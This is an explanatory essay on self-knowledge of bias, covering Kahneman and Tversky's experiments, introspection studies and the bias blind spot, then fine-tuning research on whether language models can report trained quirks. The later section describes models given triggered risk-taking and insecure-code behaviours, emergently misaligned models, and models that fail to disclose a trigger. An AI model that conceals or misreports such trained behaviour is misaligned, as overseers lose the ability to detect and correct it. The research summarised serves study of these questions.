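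Kahneman and Tversky's collaboration began with a disagreement. In *Heuristics and Biases* (2016), Kahneman recalls inviting Tversky to speak to his graduate seminar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Tversky described recent research from Michigan which had concluded that people are good intuitive statisticians. Kahneman thought this was completely wrong, and within days the two had decided to study the question together. Kahneman's own experience gave him reason to doubt the Michigan conclusion. Econlib's *Daniel Kahneman* reports that as a young psychologist in the Israeli army he had noticed himself generalising from small amounts of data.

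In *Kahneman sums up a lifetime spent probing how we think*, an interview in Princeton Alumni Weekly, Daniel Kahneman said that he and Amos Tversky looked for problems where they knew the answer but their intuition suggested a different one. When they both felt drawn to the same wrong answer, they assumed that most other people would be too, and ran a study to check.

In one example, Kahneman asks readers to guess the grade point average of Julie, a graduating senior who read fluently at age 4. He expects most of them to think of a number near 3.7. On his account, the mind judges how precocious Julie was, perhaps at the 95th percentile, and then finds the grade point average at the same percentile.

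To see the error, suppose grade averages have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and their correlation with early reading is 0.3. Matching percentiles puts Julie's grades at the 95th percentile, about 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 3.0 + 1.64 × 0.4, or about 3.7. The best prediction multiplies her advantage by the correlation, which gives 3.0 + 0.3 × 1.64 × 0.4, or about 3.2. Early reading only weakly predicts grades 17 or so years later, so the prediction should stay much closer to the average.

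People have no reason to question 3.7 until they learn this rule. They can then notice that 3.7 still comes to mind first. In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002), Kahneman says that he and Tversky were struck by how persistently intuition departed from statistical knowledge, "both in ourselves and in our colleagues".

### The law of small numbers

In their first joint study, they tested whether other experts had the same problem by surveying 84 people, including several who had written statistics textbooks, at 1969 meetings of the Mathematical Psychology Society and the American Psychological Association. *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971) opens with one of the survey questions. The reader imagines having confirmed their theory with a significant result in an experiment on 20 subjects (z = 2.23, meaning the effect is 2.23 times its standard error), and now plans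 to run 10 more subjects. The reader must estimate how likely this second group, analysed separately, is to give a significant result on a one-tailed test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction.

The median answer was 0.85. The right answer is a little under one half, even if the first experiment measured the effect accurately. The expected z is proportional to the square root of the number of subjects, so for 10 subjects it is

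2.23 × √(10/20) ≈ 1.58.

A one-tailed test at the usual 5 percent level needs a z of at least 1.645. The expected result falls just short of that, so the chance of reaching it is about 0.47. For 0.85 to be right, the second group would need about 29 subjects.

At least half of the experts answered 0.85 or more. If they had merely been careless, their answers might have scattered on both sides of 0.47. They were relying on the intuition that a small sample will closely resemble its population, which Tversky and Kahneman jokingly called the law of small numbers. The real law of large numbers applies only to large samples.

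A reviewer for Peer Community In, assessing a 2023 plan by Hong and Feldman to replicate and extend the study, called the original article "shockingly sparse" on details of its method. The 0.85 came from two small groups at conferences, so it is weak evidence of how common the error was among researchers in general. But the study did show that Kahneman and Tversky weren't the only ones who made the error, and that people could make it while knowing the relevant statistics. Kahneman notes in his lecture that researchers routinely relied on the same intuitions when choosing sample sizes for real experiments.

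### Linda

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) contains the best-known demonstration. Participants read a description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants then ranked statements about her from most to least probable. One statement was that she works as a bank teller, and another was that she is both a bank teller and an active feminist.

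"Linda is a feminist bank teller" can't be more probable than "Linda is a bank teller", because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If five out of a hundred women like Linda are bank tellers, at most five can be feminist bank tellers. But the description of Linda fits a feminist much better than a bank teller, so adding feminism makes the statement sound more like her.

In one version of the test, separate groups of students with no background in statistics each saw one of the two statements, listed with the same five others. Those who saw "feminist bank teller" gave it an average rank of 3.3, and those who saw "bank teller" gave it 4.4, where 1 is the most probable. As with the engineers and lawyers, the bias showed only when the researchers compared the groups.

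Another 88 students ranked both statements in the same list. Tversky and Kahneman expected them to notice the overlap and apply the rule, but seeing the statements together was evidently not enough. The average ranks were again 3.3 and 4.4, and 89 percent of the students ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. So did 85 percent of a group of doctoral students who had taken several advanced courses in probability, statistics and decision theory.

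Tversky and Kahneman then ran what they called "a series of increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to obey the rule. They removed the other statements and asked 142 students to choose between the two that mattered, and 85 percent still chose the feminist bank teller. Because the students might have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", the researchers changed it to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57 percent still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. When they asked people which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56 percent chose the feminist bank teller.

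Statistical training did help once the problem was this plain. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36 percent made the mistake when they rated the two statements directly. Kahneman later argued that people will override an intuition that breaks a rule they accept if they think of the rule in time. The doctoral students who saw the longer list apparently didn't think of it.

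The history of the Linda problem shows what each part of the method contributed. By noticing their own intuitions, Kahneman and Tversky got the idea that resemblance would make the less probable statement seem more probable. They couldn't tell from this how many other people would make the mistake, or how hard it would be to prevent. Their own guess about that was wrong, and only the experiments corrected it. (Whether probability theory was the right standard for the students' answers is a separate dispute.)

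### Asking for numbers of people

Asking for counts instead of percentages reduced errors much more than other changes of wording did. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. Sixty-five percent gave a higher figure for the second, narrower group. The error rate dropped to 25 percent when students were asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, and to 11 percent when they also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting individual cases makes it easier to see that one group lies inside the other.

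The same change reduces errors on the Linda problem. The blog post *So You Think You're a Bayesian?* cites the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's figure that only 22 percent of people make the error when asked how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers and how many are bank tellers active in the feminist movement.

It is less clear that frequencies weaken the intuition itself. Kahneman tested this with Ralph Hertwig, who disagreed with him, and Barbara Mellers, who acted as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), separate groups each estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted one description. In the first experiment, where each participant also judged one unrelated description, the average estimate was 24.6 for "bank tellers" and 40.2 for bank tellers who "are active in the feminist movement", so the error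 persisted.

Hertwig suspected that the unrelated item was causing the error. Without it, the two averages were almost identical, at 21.4 and 21.8. Kahneman then proposed adding five unrelated items and asking people to rank all the descriptions before estimating numbers, and the error came back (14.3 against 22.8). He thought that comparing several descriptions encourages people to judge by resemblance, while seeing only one encourages analysis. Hertwig interpreted the results differently, and they never agreed. But the first and third experiments show that asking for numbers doesn't reliably remove the error when nobody sees both descriptions. Asking for numbers most clearly helps people who see both to notice the conflict.

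### Could one person have found these biases alone?

Many people judge that Linda, a character in a test question, is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They wouldn't need statistics to catch the error, only the fact that feminist bank tellers are bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman found that most students without statistical training noticed this fact in the plain versions of the problem but didn't see that it settled which was more likely. One student accepted the rule afterwards and said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." A group of 24 physicians who made similar mistakes about patients' symptoms could recognise them at once, but only after the researchers pointed them out. Most of the physicians seemed surprised and dismayed.

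In everyday life, people rarely see both halves of such a contradiction. Kahneman's lecture describes an experiment by Christopher Hsee in which people priced sets of dinnerware in a clearance sale. One set had 24 pieces in good condition. The other had the same 24 plus 16 more, of which 7 were good and 9 broken. Among people who saw only one set, those shown the smaller offered an average of $33 and those shown the larger offered $23. People who saw both would pay more for the larger one. A shopper who saw only the larger set could find the mistake without any mathematics by asking what they would pay without the extra pieces, but they would have little reason to ask.

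Even then, the shopper would have found only one mistake, which isn't enough to show a bias. If they tested themselves on similar cases, they might learn to spot the trick. Kahneman warns that people who answer many variants of a problem start to calculate their answers mechanically, so the later answers no longer show their intuition.

The law of small numbers is harder to discover without statistics, since an estimate of 0.85 doesn't contradict anything obvious. A researcher could still discover the error by tallying predictions against results, as a weather forecaster can, but few would run enough follow-up experiments and write down their expectations beforehand.

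Other people can make up for some of this. *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2009) found that significantly fewer people made the Linda error when they had a mild financial incentive to answer correctly, and that letting people consult one another reduced the error further. But money doesn't always help. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 125 students bet on sequences of dice rolls with real payoffs, and 65 percent chose a sequence that was necessarily less likely than another on offer. Consultation can help with a problem like Linda because one person who sees the rule can explain it to the rest. Kinnebrook and Maskelyne, who argued for months, had no such rule to appeal to.

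The group experiments also don't show whether a particular person would make an error. A trained graduate student who learns that 36 percent of trained graduate students made the Linda error learns only that they might make it too. Kahneman studied these biases for decades, but when the interviewer asked whether he had become a more careful thinker, he said no. "My intuitions haven't really changed at all," he said. He could sometimes recognise a situation in which he was prone to error, but he was better at spotting other people's mistakes than his own.

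## How well do people see their own bias by looking inward?

People can usually give a reason for a choice at once, but Nisbett and Wilson doubted that they find it by observing how they chose. In one of their studies, interviewers in a shop showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was of the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

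The researchers had tried to influence people's choices through the smell of the clothes, which didn't work, and they found the position effect by accident. A shopper could hardly have found it from a single choice, because someone choosing at random would also pick the right-hand pair a quarter of the time.

### Reasons that a stranger could have guessed

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a choice. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may have asked why people enjoy parties, then checked that none of their enemies had been there. Similarly, someone who prefers a pair of stockings might credit its fine weave and overlook its place on the table, because position doesn't seem like a plausible reason to prefer it.

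If this is right, someone who wasn't involved should be able to give the same explanations. In another study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene (less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale), yet 86 percent of those who read the description said it increased the impact. Students whose copies had lacked the description then read it and predicted what difference it would have made. Their predictions were very close to the other students' mistaken reports.

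An outsider comparison tests whether an agent's account of itself is more accurate than an observer's with the same information. Nisbett and Wilson's most detailed example is an experiment that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for that person.

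| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with the real effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The 0.94 for intelligence doesn't show self-knowledge, because the observers' guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects. The observers were presumably so accurate because everyone knows that good grades make a person seem intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Researchers have since applied the same test to language models.

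### How far the evidence goes

The experiment can't establish that participants had no insight, because each correlation covers only five details. With so few, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.85 and 0.91. When other psychologists reanalysed the data, they found clear evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them.

Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that similarity between participants' and observers' answers is a confounded test of access. In the intelligence ratings, for example, a participant may have noticed the grades affecting her opinion while an observer guessed that they would, and both would give the same right answer. Shared mistakes are better evidence against introspection. If the students had been able to observe what moved them in Updike's scene, it would be odd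 for them to make the same mistake as people who had read it without the crib.

Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in daily life. They admit, though, that they chose badly, since most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected not to matter had one. Their theories about what sways people were about as unreliable as their participants' reports.

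Even a real influence may be only part of the reason for an answer. In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later named a detergent, among other things. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 percent. So about half of the students who gave an intended answer would have given it anyway, and someone who explained their choice by saying "My mother uses Tide" may have been right. Asking specifically about the word pairs led about a third of students to say the pairs had probably affected their answers, but these reports didn't match the size of the effect. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for another, about 2.4 times as many people reported one as the pairs had actually influenced.

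A recent philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study by confusing a decision process with its psychological causes. On this view, a shopper might know that she compared the pairs and settled on one without knowing what caused her to settle on it. This may justify trusting some introspection, but it doesn't help someone looking for a bias, who needs to know what caused the judgement.

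### The bias blind spot

People who can't see a bias at work in themselves could still infer that they probably have it, since most people do. But they tend to rate themselves as less biased than others. In one study from *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross gave 24 Stanford students neutral descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a nine-point scale, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75.

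Stanford students might really be less biased than the average American, so the researchers asked 30 students in the next year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller, but the students still rated themselves as less biased, at 5.05 against 5.85 for their classmates. If everyone in a class rated themselves and their average classmate correctly, the two averages would be the same. But as with the rain forecaster whose probabilities added up to 1.2, the gap doesn't show whether the students misjudged themselves, their classmates or both.

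The second survey also asked about procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy, which is the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. For these, students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates (5.68 against 5.05), though the difference could have been chance. People can feel themselves putting off a task, and they notice a missed deadline when it passes. The planning fallacy gives no warning while someone is making the plan, but they find out about it later. (Pronin and colleagues remark that in their own experience this doesn't prevent the next missed deadline.)

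They tested this explanation on 76 travellers at San Francisco airport, using a longer list of biases. Six other people had rated how aware people eventually become of having shown each bias. Travellers rated themselves about half a point less susceptible than their fellow travellers to biases that people seldom notice, but about equally susceptible to the ones they do notice. However, the seldom-noticed biases also tended to be more embarrassing, and embarrassment predicted the travellers' ratings at least as well as noticeability did, so we can't tell from the survey whether people fail to see these biases in themselves or would rather not admit them.

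Telling people about a bias right after they have shown it doesn't seem to help much. In a further study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. After reading that 70 to 80 percent of people overrate themselves in this way, only 19 of the 79 said that an objective measure would be less favourable. The other 60 stood by their ratings or said they had been too modest. Some were surely right, but 60 is about two thirds of the whole group, and at most half of a group can be above its middle.

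In the last study, pairs of students took a supposed test of social intelligence. The experimenter told one student in each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly, regardless of their answers. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the successful student thought the test more valid than the unsuccessful one did. The researchers then described this self-serving tendency and asked these students how much the scores had influenced their own opinion of the test and their partner's. On a seven-point scale, their average rating was 4.30 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves.

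Nearly all of that difference came from the successful students, who rated their own bias at 3.67 and their partner's at 5.00. The unsuccessful students rated themselves and their partners similarly (3.40 and 3.60). Bias may be easier to see in someone who blames the test for a bad score than in someone who praises it after a good one.

### Judging oneself by thoughts and others by behaviour

Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, argue that the bias blind spot arises because people use different evidence for themselves and for others. When people check themselves for bias, they look for biased thoughts or motives and usually find none, but they judge whether someone else is biased by what that person does.

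In one experiment described in Pronin's chapter in Zanna's *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology* (2009), researchers told everyone who took a social intelligence test that they had scored badly, then asked them to think aloud about whether the test was valid. Observers saw each person's score and opinion of the test. How harshly test-takers criticised the test had a correlation of 0.48 with observers' ratings of their bias, but only 0.17 with their ratings of their own bias. Another experiment, on rating oneself better than average, gave a similar result (0.34 for observers' ratings and 0.09 for self-ratings).

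Half of the observers also heard a recording of the test-taker's thoughts, which made no difference to how biased they thought the person was. Only 3 of the 27 test-takers had shown any awareness in their thoughts that they might be biased. Most observers believed the recordings were genuine, but they evidently didn't treat a lack of biased thoughts as evidence that the person was unbiased.

These samples are small. With 27 test-takers, a correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the test-takers may have paid as much attention to their own behaviour as the observers did. The second experiment found a difference in the same direction, so chance is a less likely explanation, but the size of the difference is still uncertain.

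Other experiments in the chapter show that people can notice a bias when it produces conscious thoughts. In one, students voted on invented ballot proposals that the researchers had randomly labelled as Democratic or Republican. The labels strongly influenced the votes. Voters who had consciously thought about their party's position were more likely to admit that it had influenced them, and in this case the thought reflected a real influence.

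People can also infer from a feeling that they are biased when their answers show no bias. Students at an elite university read about a supposed plan to mark down applicants from the north-eastern United States. Those from the Northeast rated themselves as biased about it, apparently because reading it had irritated them. But when the experimenter said that the purple paper it was printed on tended to annoy people, they no longer rated themselves as especially biased. Ninety-one percent of the students opposed the plan, and north-easterners opposed it no more than the rest, though irritation may have changed their reasons.

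People also misread disagreement, an outside clue that could mean either person is biased. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) argue in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* that people generally assume they see things as they are, so they explain disagreement by a distortion in the other person's view. In a study that Pronin (2006) describes in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, the more American students disagreed with a fellow student about how to respond to terrorism, the more biased they thought that student was. Maskelyne likewise attributed the gap between his times and Kinnebrook's to error on Kinnebrook's part.

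### Intelligence is little protection

In *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that people with higher cognitive ability did not have smaller blind spots for classic biases from Tversky and Kahneman's tradition. If anything, their blind spots were larger. People without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases than people with one.

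Most biases are weaker in people of higher ability, according to West and colleagues. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the new yorker article on cognitive biases*, points this out and criticises a magazine article for misreading their study as showing that intelligent people are more biased. So an intelligent person who claims to be less biased than average may well be right, though not necessarily because they have looked inward and checked.

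In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) built a questionnaire about 14 biases to measure how much people's blind spots differ in size. People with larger blind spots gave less weight to others' advice and benefited less from training meant to reduce a different bias. This makes the blind spot worse than an ordinary mistake about oneself, because it weakens the effect of advice and training that might correct it. Carnegie Mellon University reported in a summary of the research that only one of 661 adults said they were more biased than the average person.

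That figure probably exaggerates how universal the blind spot is. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) had 653 people each answer half of the same 14 items. On a seven-point scale, people rated themselves on average 0.53 points less biased than the average respondent. The published statistics imply a standard deviation of about 0.98 for this difference. If the differences follow a bell curve, nearly three in ten people rated themselves as more biased than average.

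### Which explanations survive?

Mandel and colleagues tested three explanations for the blind spot in two experiments, the second with 404 people. They reject the explanation that people with large blind spots are less biased, which would make their ratings partly accurate. Higher cognitive ability did go with a larger blind spot, though weakly (a correlation of 0.20 in both experiments). But when the researchers measured six biases directly, people with a larger blind spot for a given bias were no less prone to it, except for the halo effect (letting a good impression of someone colour the judgement of their other qualities).

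Pronin and Kugler's explanation did somewhat better. They had found that people reported relying more on introspection when judging themselves and more on how people generally behave when judging others. In the new experiment, people said they relied more on general behaviour than on introspection in both cases (4.67 against 4.38 for themselves, 4.80 against 4.35 for others), though the difference was smaller when they judged themselves, as the theory would suggest. But people's relative reliance on introspection accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in their blind spots, and it no longer reliably predicted them once the researchers controlled for cognitive ability and open-mindedness.

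This test has a circularity problem, because both studies asked people how they had reached a judgement. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people may answer such questions with a theory of how one should judge oneself and others. The weak result therefore counts less against Pronin and Kugler than it seems to, and their own questionnaire result counts less in their favour. The thinking-aloud experiments avoid this problem because they compare ratings of bias with what people did.

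The best-supported explanation is that the questionnaire itself produces much of the blind spot. Participants read that psychologists have found a bias in people, and are then asked about the average person. A cooperative participant repeats what they have just read, but they have read nothing about whether they personally have the bias. If this explanation is right, ratings of others should be high and fairly uniform, and ratings of oneself should vary more. This pattern appeared in both experiments. In the first, 74 percent of people rated others above the middle of the scale on average, while only 50 percent rated themselves above it. Pronin and colleagues' first survey also fits this explanation, because students rated a parent, whom they knew well, much as they rated themselves.

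This support is indirect, because Mandel and colleagues didn't run the obvious test of varying what participants read about people in general. Ratings of others might instead be more uniform because people know little about the average respondent and give a safe answer. The explanation also doesn't easily explain why the planning fallacy, which is just as much a finding about people in general, produced no blind spot, or why successful test-takers saw more bias in a particular partner than in themselves.

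The gap in ratings is easy to reproduce, but its size is a poor measure of how badly people judge their own bias. Pronin and Kugler also found that the gap disappeared after students read an article about unconscious influences and the limits of introspection. The article may have taught them that noticing no biased thoughts doesn't mean they are unbiased, or that the general finding applied to them too. Either way, they learned only that they were probably biased. The experiment didn't test whether they could find the bias in any particular judgement.

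### What people can tell about themselves

On other questions, people do know more about themselves than they could by guessing. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures when, for example, faces from one social group share a response key with pleasant words. A faster response suggests a stronger association, and psychologists often described such associations as unconscious. But in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes*, Hahn, Judd and colleagues (2014) asked people to predict their results on several of these tests before taking them. People predicted surprisingly well which groups they would respond to more favourably, even when this differed from the attitudes they openly endorsed.

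Most people in a culture may show similar patterns, so someone could predict their own results well from a theory about people in general. To check for this, Hahn and colleagues also asked participants to predict other people's results. Participants' predictions for themselves matched their own results better than their predictions for others did, which suggests some insight beyond general knowledge. Morris and Kurdi (2023) addressed the concern that people might infer their scores from obvious facts about themselves, such as which groups they belong to. They tested a much wider range of attitudes and compared people's predictions with those of outside observers. People still predicted their own scores better than the observers did, so introspection seems to pass the outsider comparison here, unlike in the Nisbett and Bellows experiment.

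People can predict a test score without knowing how the attitude it measures formed. They can look at a picture, notice a slight warmth or unease, and base the prediction on that. They may have no idea where the feeling came from or whether it will affect a hiring decision.

Friends can judge some of a person's traits more accurately than the person can. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, compared people's descriptions of themselves with those by friends and strangers, and checked them all against tests and behaviour in the laboratory. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and self-esteem, which are largely internal. Friends were better judges of intelligence and creativity, where people have a strong interest in a flattering answer. Even strangers judged talkativeness well, since anyone can observe it. People's extra information about themselves made them better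 judges only when they had little at stake in the answer.

Being rated as biased is embarrassing, as is being rated as unintelligent. Bias is also harder to observe than talkativeness, since a single judgement seldom shows it. A friend who has watched someone argue for years may have better evidence of that person's bias than the person does.

### Feelings and their effects

Looking inward works best when there is something to notice, such as a feeling of irritation, a thought about one's party or a habit of putting things off. People can also be right about an influence they can't observe if their theory of it is right, as with the effect of grades on judgements of intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson make the same point about stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, who can partly report how much weight they give to different evidence. They learned rules for weighing evidence in their training,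 so they may be recalling those rules.

People can't detect the influence of a pair of stockings' position by either route, because it produces no feeling of being pushed and seems an absurd reason for a preference. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be particularly blind to influences like this, such as the order in which they see things and the contrast with what they saw just before. For these influences, finding no biased thoughts is very weak evidence of being unbiased. Suppose someone thinks they are equally likely to be biased or unbiased, and that introspection reveals a bias, when there is one, one time in nine, roughly the share of test-takers who noticed theirs. If they look and find nothing, the probability that they are biased falls only from 50 to 47 percent, even if introspection never gives a false alarm.

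Ms. Green, a law partner, wonders whether race influenced her opinion of a job applicant. She can probably tell whether she felt uneasy during the interview, and she might even be able to predict her score on an implicit attitude test. But she couldn't learn from either whether she would have found a white applicant with the same manner arrogant. For that, she would need to know how she judges other applicants.

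## Can a language model report a bias that training gave it?

When Ms. Green asks herself whether she is biased, nobody can check her answer because nobody knows the truth. With a language model, researchers can avoid this problem by giving it a quirk themselves. They fine-tune the model on examples that show the quirk without naming it, ask the model about itself in a new conversation, and compare its answer with what they trained it to do.

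### Models that call themselves risk-takers

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, trained models to choose between a risky option and a safe one in various invented scenarios. The training examples always treated the risky option as correct but never labeled it as risky. The researchers then asked a model how it would describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries. It answered "Risk-seeking", in an exchange that Lindsey (2026) quotes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

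*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments on openly available models. The model trained to take risks described itself as risk-taking in all of its answers. A model trained to write insecure code acknowledged this in 82 to 85 percent of its answers, depending on how much of the model the training could change. A third model learned a game in which it leads the other person to say a certain word, such as "ring", without saying it first. When asked which word it wanted to hear, it pointed to the right one in 56 to 72 percent of its answers. One of the questions listed ten words, so guessing on that question would be right 10 percent of the time.

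### Five hundred random preferences

"Risk-seeking" is one of only two likely answers, so Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, set a harder test. They took 100 characters and gave each one kind of choice to make. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and for each character the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100. The character picked whichever option had the higher total:

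w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here each w is a weight and each x is an attribute on a common scale. Suppose two of the attributes are ceiling height, which Macbeth weights at 80, and floor area, which he weights at −50. Counting only these two, a condo that scores 0.9 on height and 0.8 on area gets a total of 72 − 40 = 32. A much smaller condo with a lower ceiling, scoring 0.5 on height and 0.1 on area, gets 40 − 5 = 35, so Macbeth chooses the smaller condo.

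The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all, without showing them any of the weights. They used the models' later choices to work out which weights the models had learned, and these were close to the intended ones (correlations of 0.84 and 0.87). They then asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute, in separate conversations so that the models couldn't look back at their own choices. The models also couldn't guess the weights from common sense, because Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

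| Correlation of reported weights with the weights the trained model used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The last row covers only characters that the further training left out. That training also improved the models' reports about preferences they already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. With a correlation of 0.54, the reported weights account for only about 29 percent of the variation in the real ones. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

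*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. The experiment tests whether the model knows a stable trait of its own, not whether it knows how it reached a particular answer. This limitation matters little for finding a bias, which is also a stable trait. But such a report can at best measure a bias, and the model might still not recognise when the bias is affecting its current answer.

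### Looking inward or leaning one way

A less impressive explanation for the risk results is that training may push all of the model's output towards the trait, including its descriptions of itself. A model pushed towards risk would pick risky gambles and, for the same reason, answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety, without needing to examine anything. Plunkett and colleagues raise this possibility about Betley's experiments and concede that their own training might have had a similar side effect.

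In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found good evidence for such a push. As a model processes text, each of its layers passes on long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to one layer's activations. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on the risk task by training a small add-on, which behaved much like a steering vector. It changed the activations in nearly the same direction whether the model was reading a training example or a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

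They then trained a single steering vector from scratch, using only the choices. A model with this vector added identified itself as risky at least as reliably as the fine-tuned model did. When they instead trained a model to play safe, the words that best matched the direction of the resulting change included "cautious" and "lowering", but also the seemingly unrelated "clarinet".

Lindsey takes the same finding as evidence of introspection, because the model could describe the tendency the vector produced even though the vector came from training on choices alone. He suggests the mechanism may be like the one in his own experiments, where he inserted a concept into a model's activations and the best models detected and named it about 20 percent of the time.

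The disagreement is about what counts as introspection. Lindsey requires a self-description to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes, without the model inferring that state from its earlier outputs. The model must also represent the state internally as its own before putting it into words. To illustrate this last condition, Lindsey imagines someone stimulating a model to say "love" and asking what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because of the stimulation, without having recognised any internal state. The risk experiments don't rule out that the model says "risk" in the same way, so by Lindsey's conditions they are weak evidence of introspection.

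A push would also explain a result in Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff's *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on data known to make models broadly harmful, then on data known to reverse the effect. The harmful versions rated themselves as more harmful than the original and repaired versions did.

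The 500 random weights are harder to explain this way, because no single push could make a model prefer low ceilings for Macbeth and something unrelated for Thor. But training might store each preference where the model uses it both to choose and to describe what it prefers. The model would then report its preferences accurately without inspecting its choices.

### Learning a preference before being able to state it

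In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of open models whose internal workings they could examine. Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, described its new preferences accurately. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters tended to report the opposite of their actual preferences, and nobody has explained why.

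Even the largest model acted on the bias that training gave it long before it could report that bias accurately. Partway through training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, while its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

Atkinson and colleagues then looked for an internal difference between models that reported accurately and models that didn't. They scored each part of a model's add-on by how much it contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. The two sets of scores were more similar in the accurate models (an average similarity of 0.34, against 0.08 in the inaccurate ones), which means the accurate models used more of the same parts for both tasks. The two groups overlapped, so the method can't reliably classify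 a single model.

How well a model reported its preferences also depended on where training stored them. A Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters reported them poorly when training could change all 40 of its layers, and much better when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a preference has to be stored early enough in the network for the parts that put things into words to use it.

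When the report and the choice rely on the same parts of the model, that is evidence that they have a common cause, which makes the report better than a lucky guess. It isn't evidence that the model introspects, because a preference that feeds directly into both would produce the same overlap. This may not matter much to someone who only wants to find the bias, since a report caused by the bias carries information about it whether or not the model introspects.

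It does matter for which biases a model can report. A push towards flattery or self-promotion could easily produce a flattering self-description. A push is also a poor way to learn about a quirk that shows only under certain conditions. Wang and colleagues trained models to take risks when a trigger appeared in the prompt and to play safe otherwise. The models did this almost perfectly, but were worse than the untrained model at reporting that they had a trigger. (Betley and colleagues had better results with the same task.)

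### Models trained not to confess

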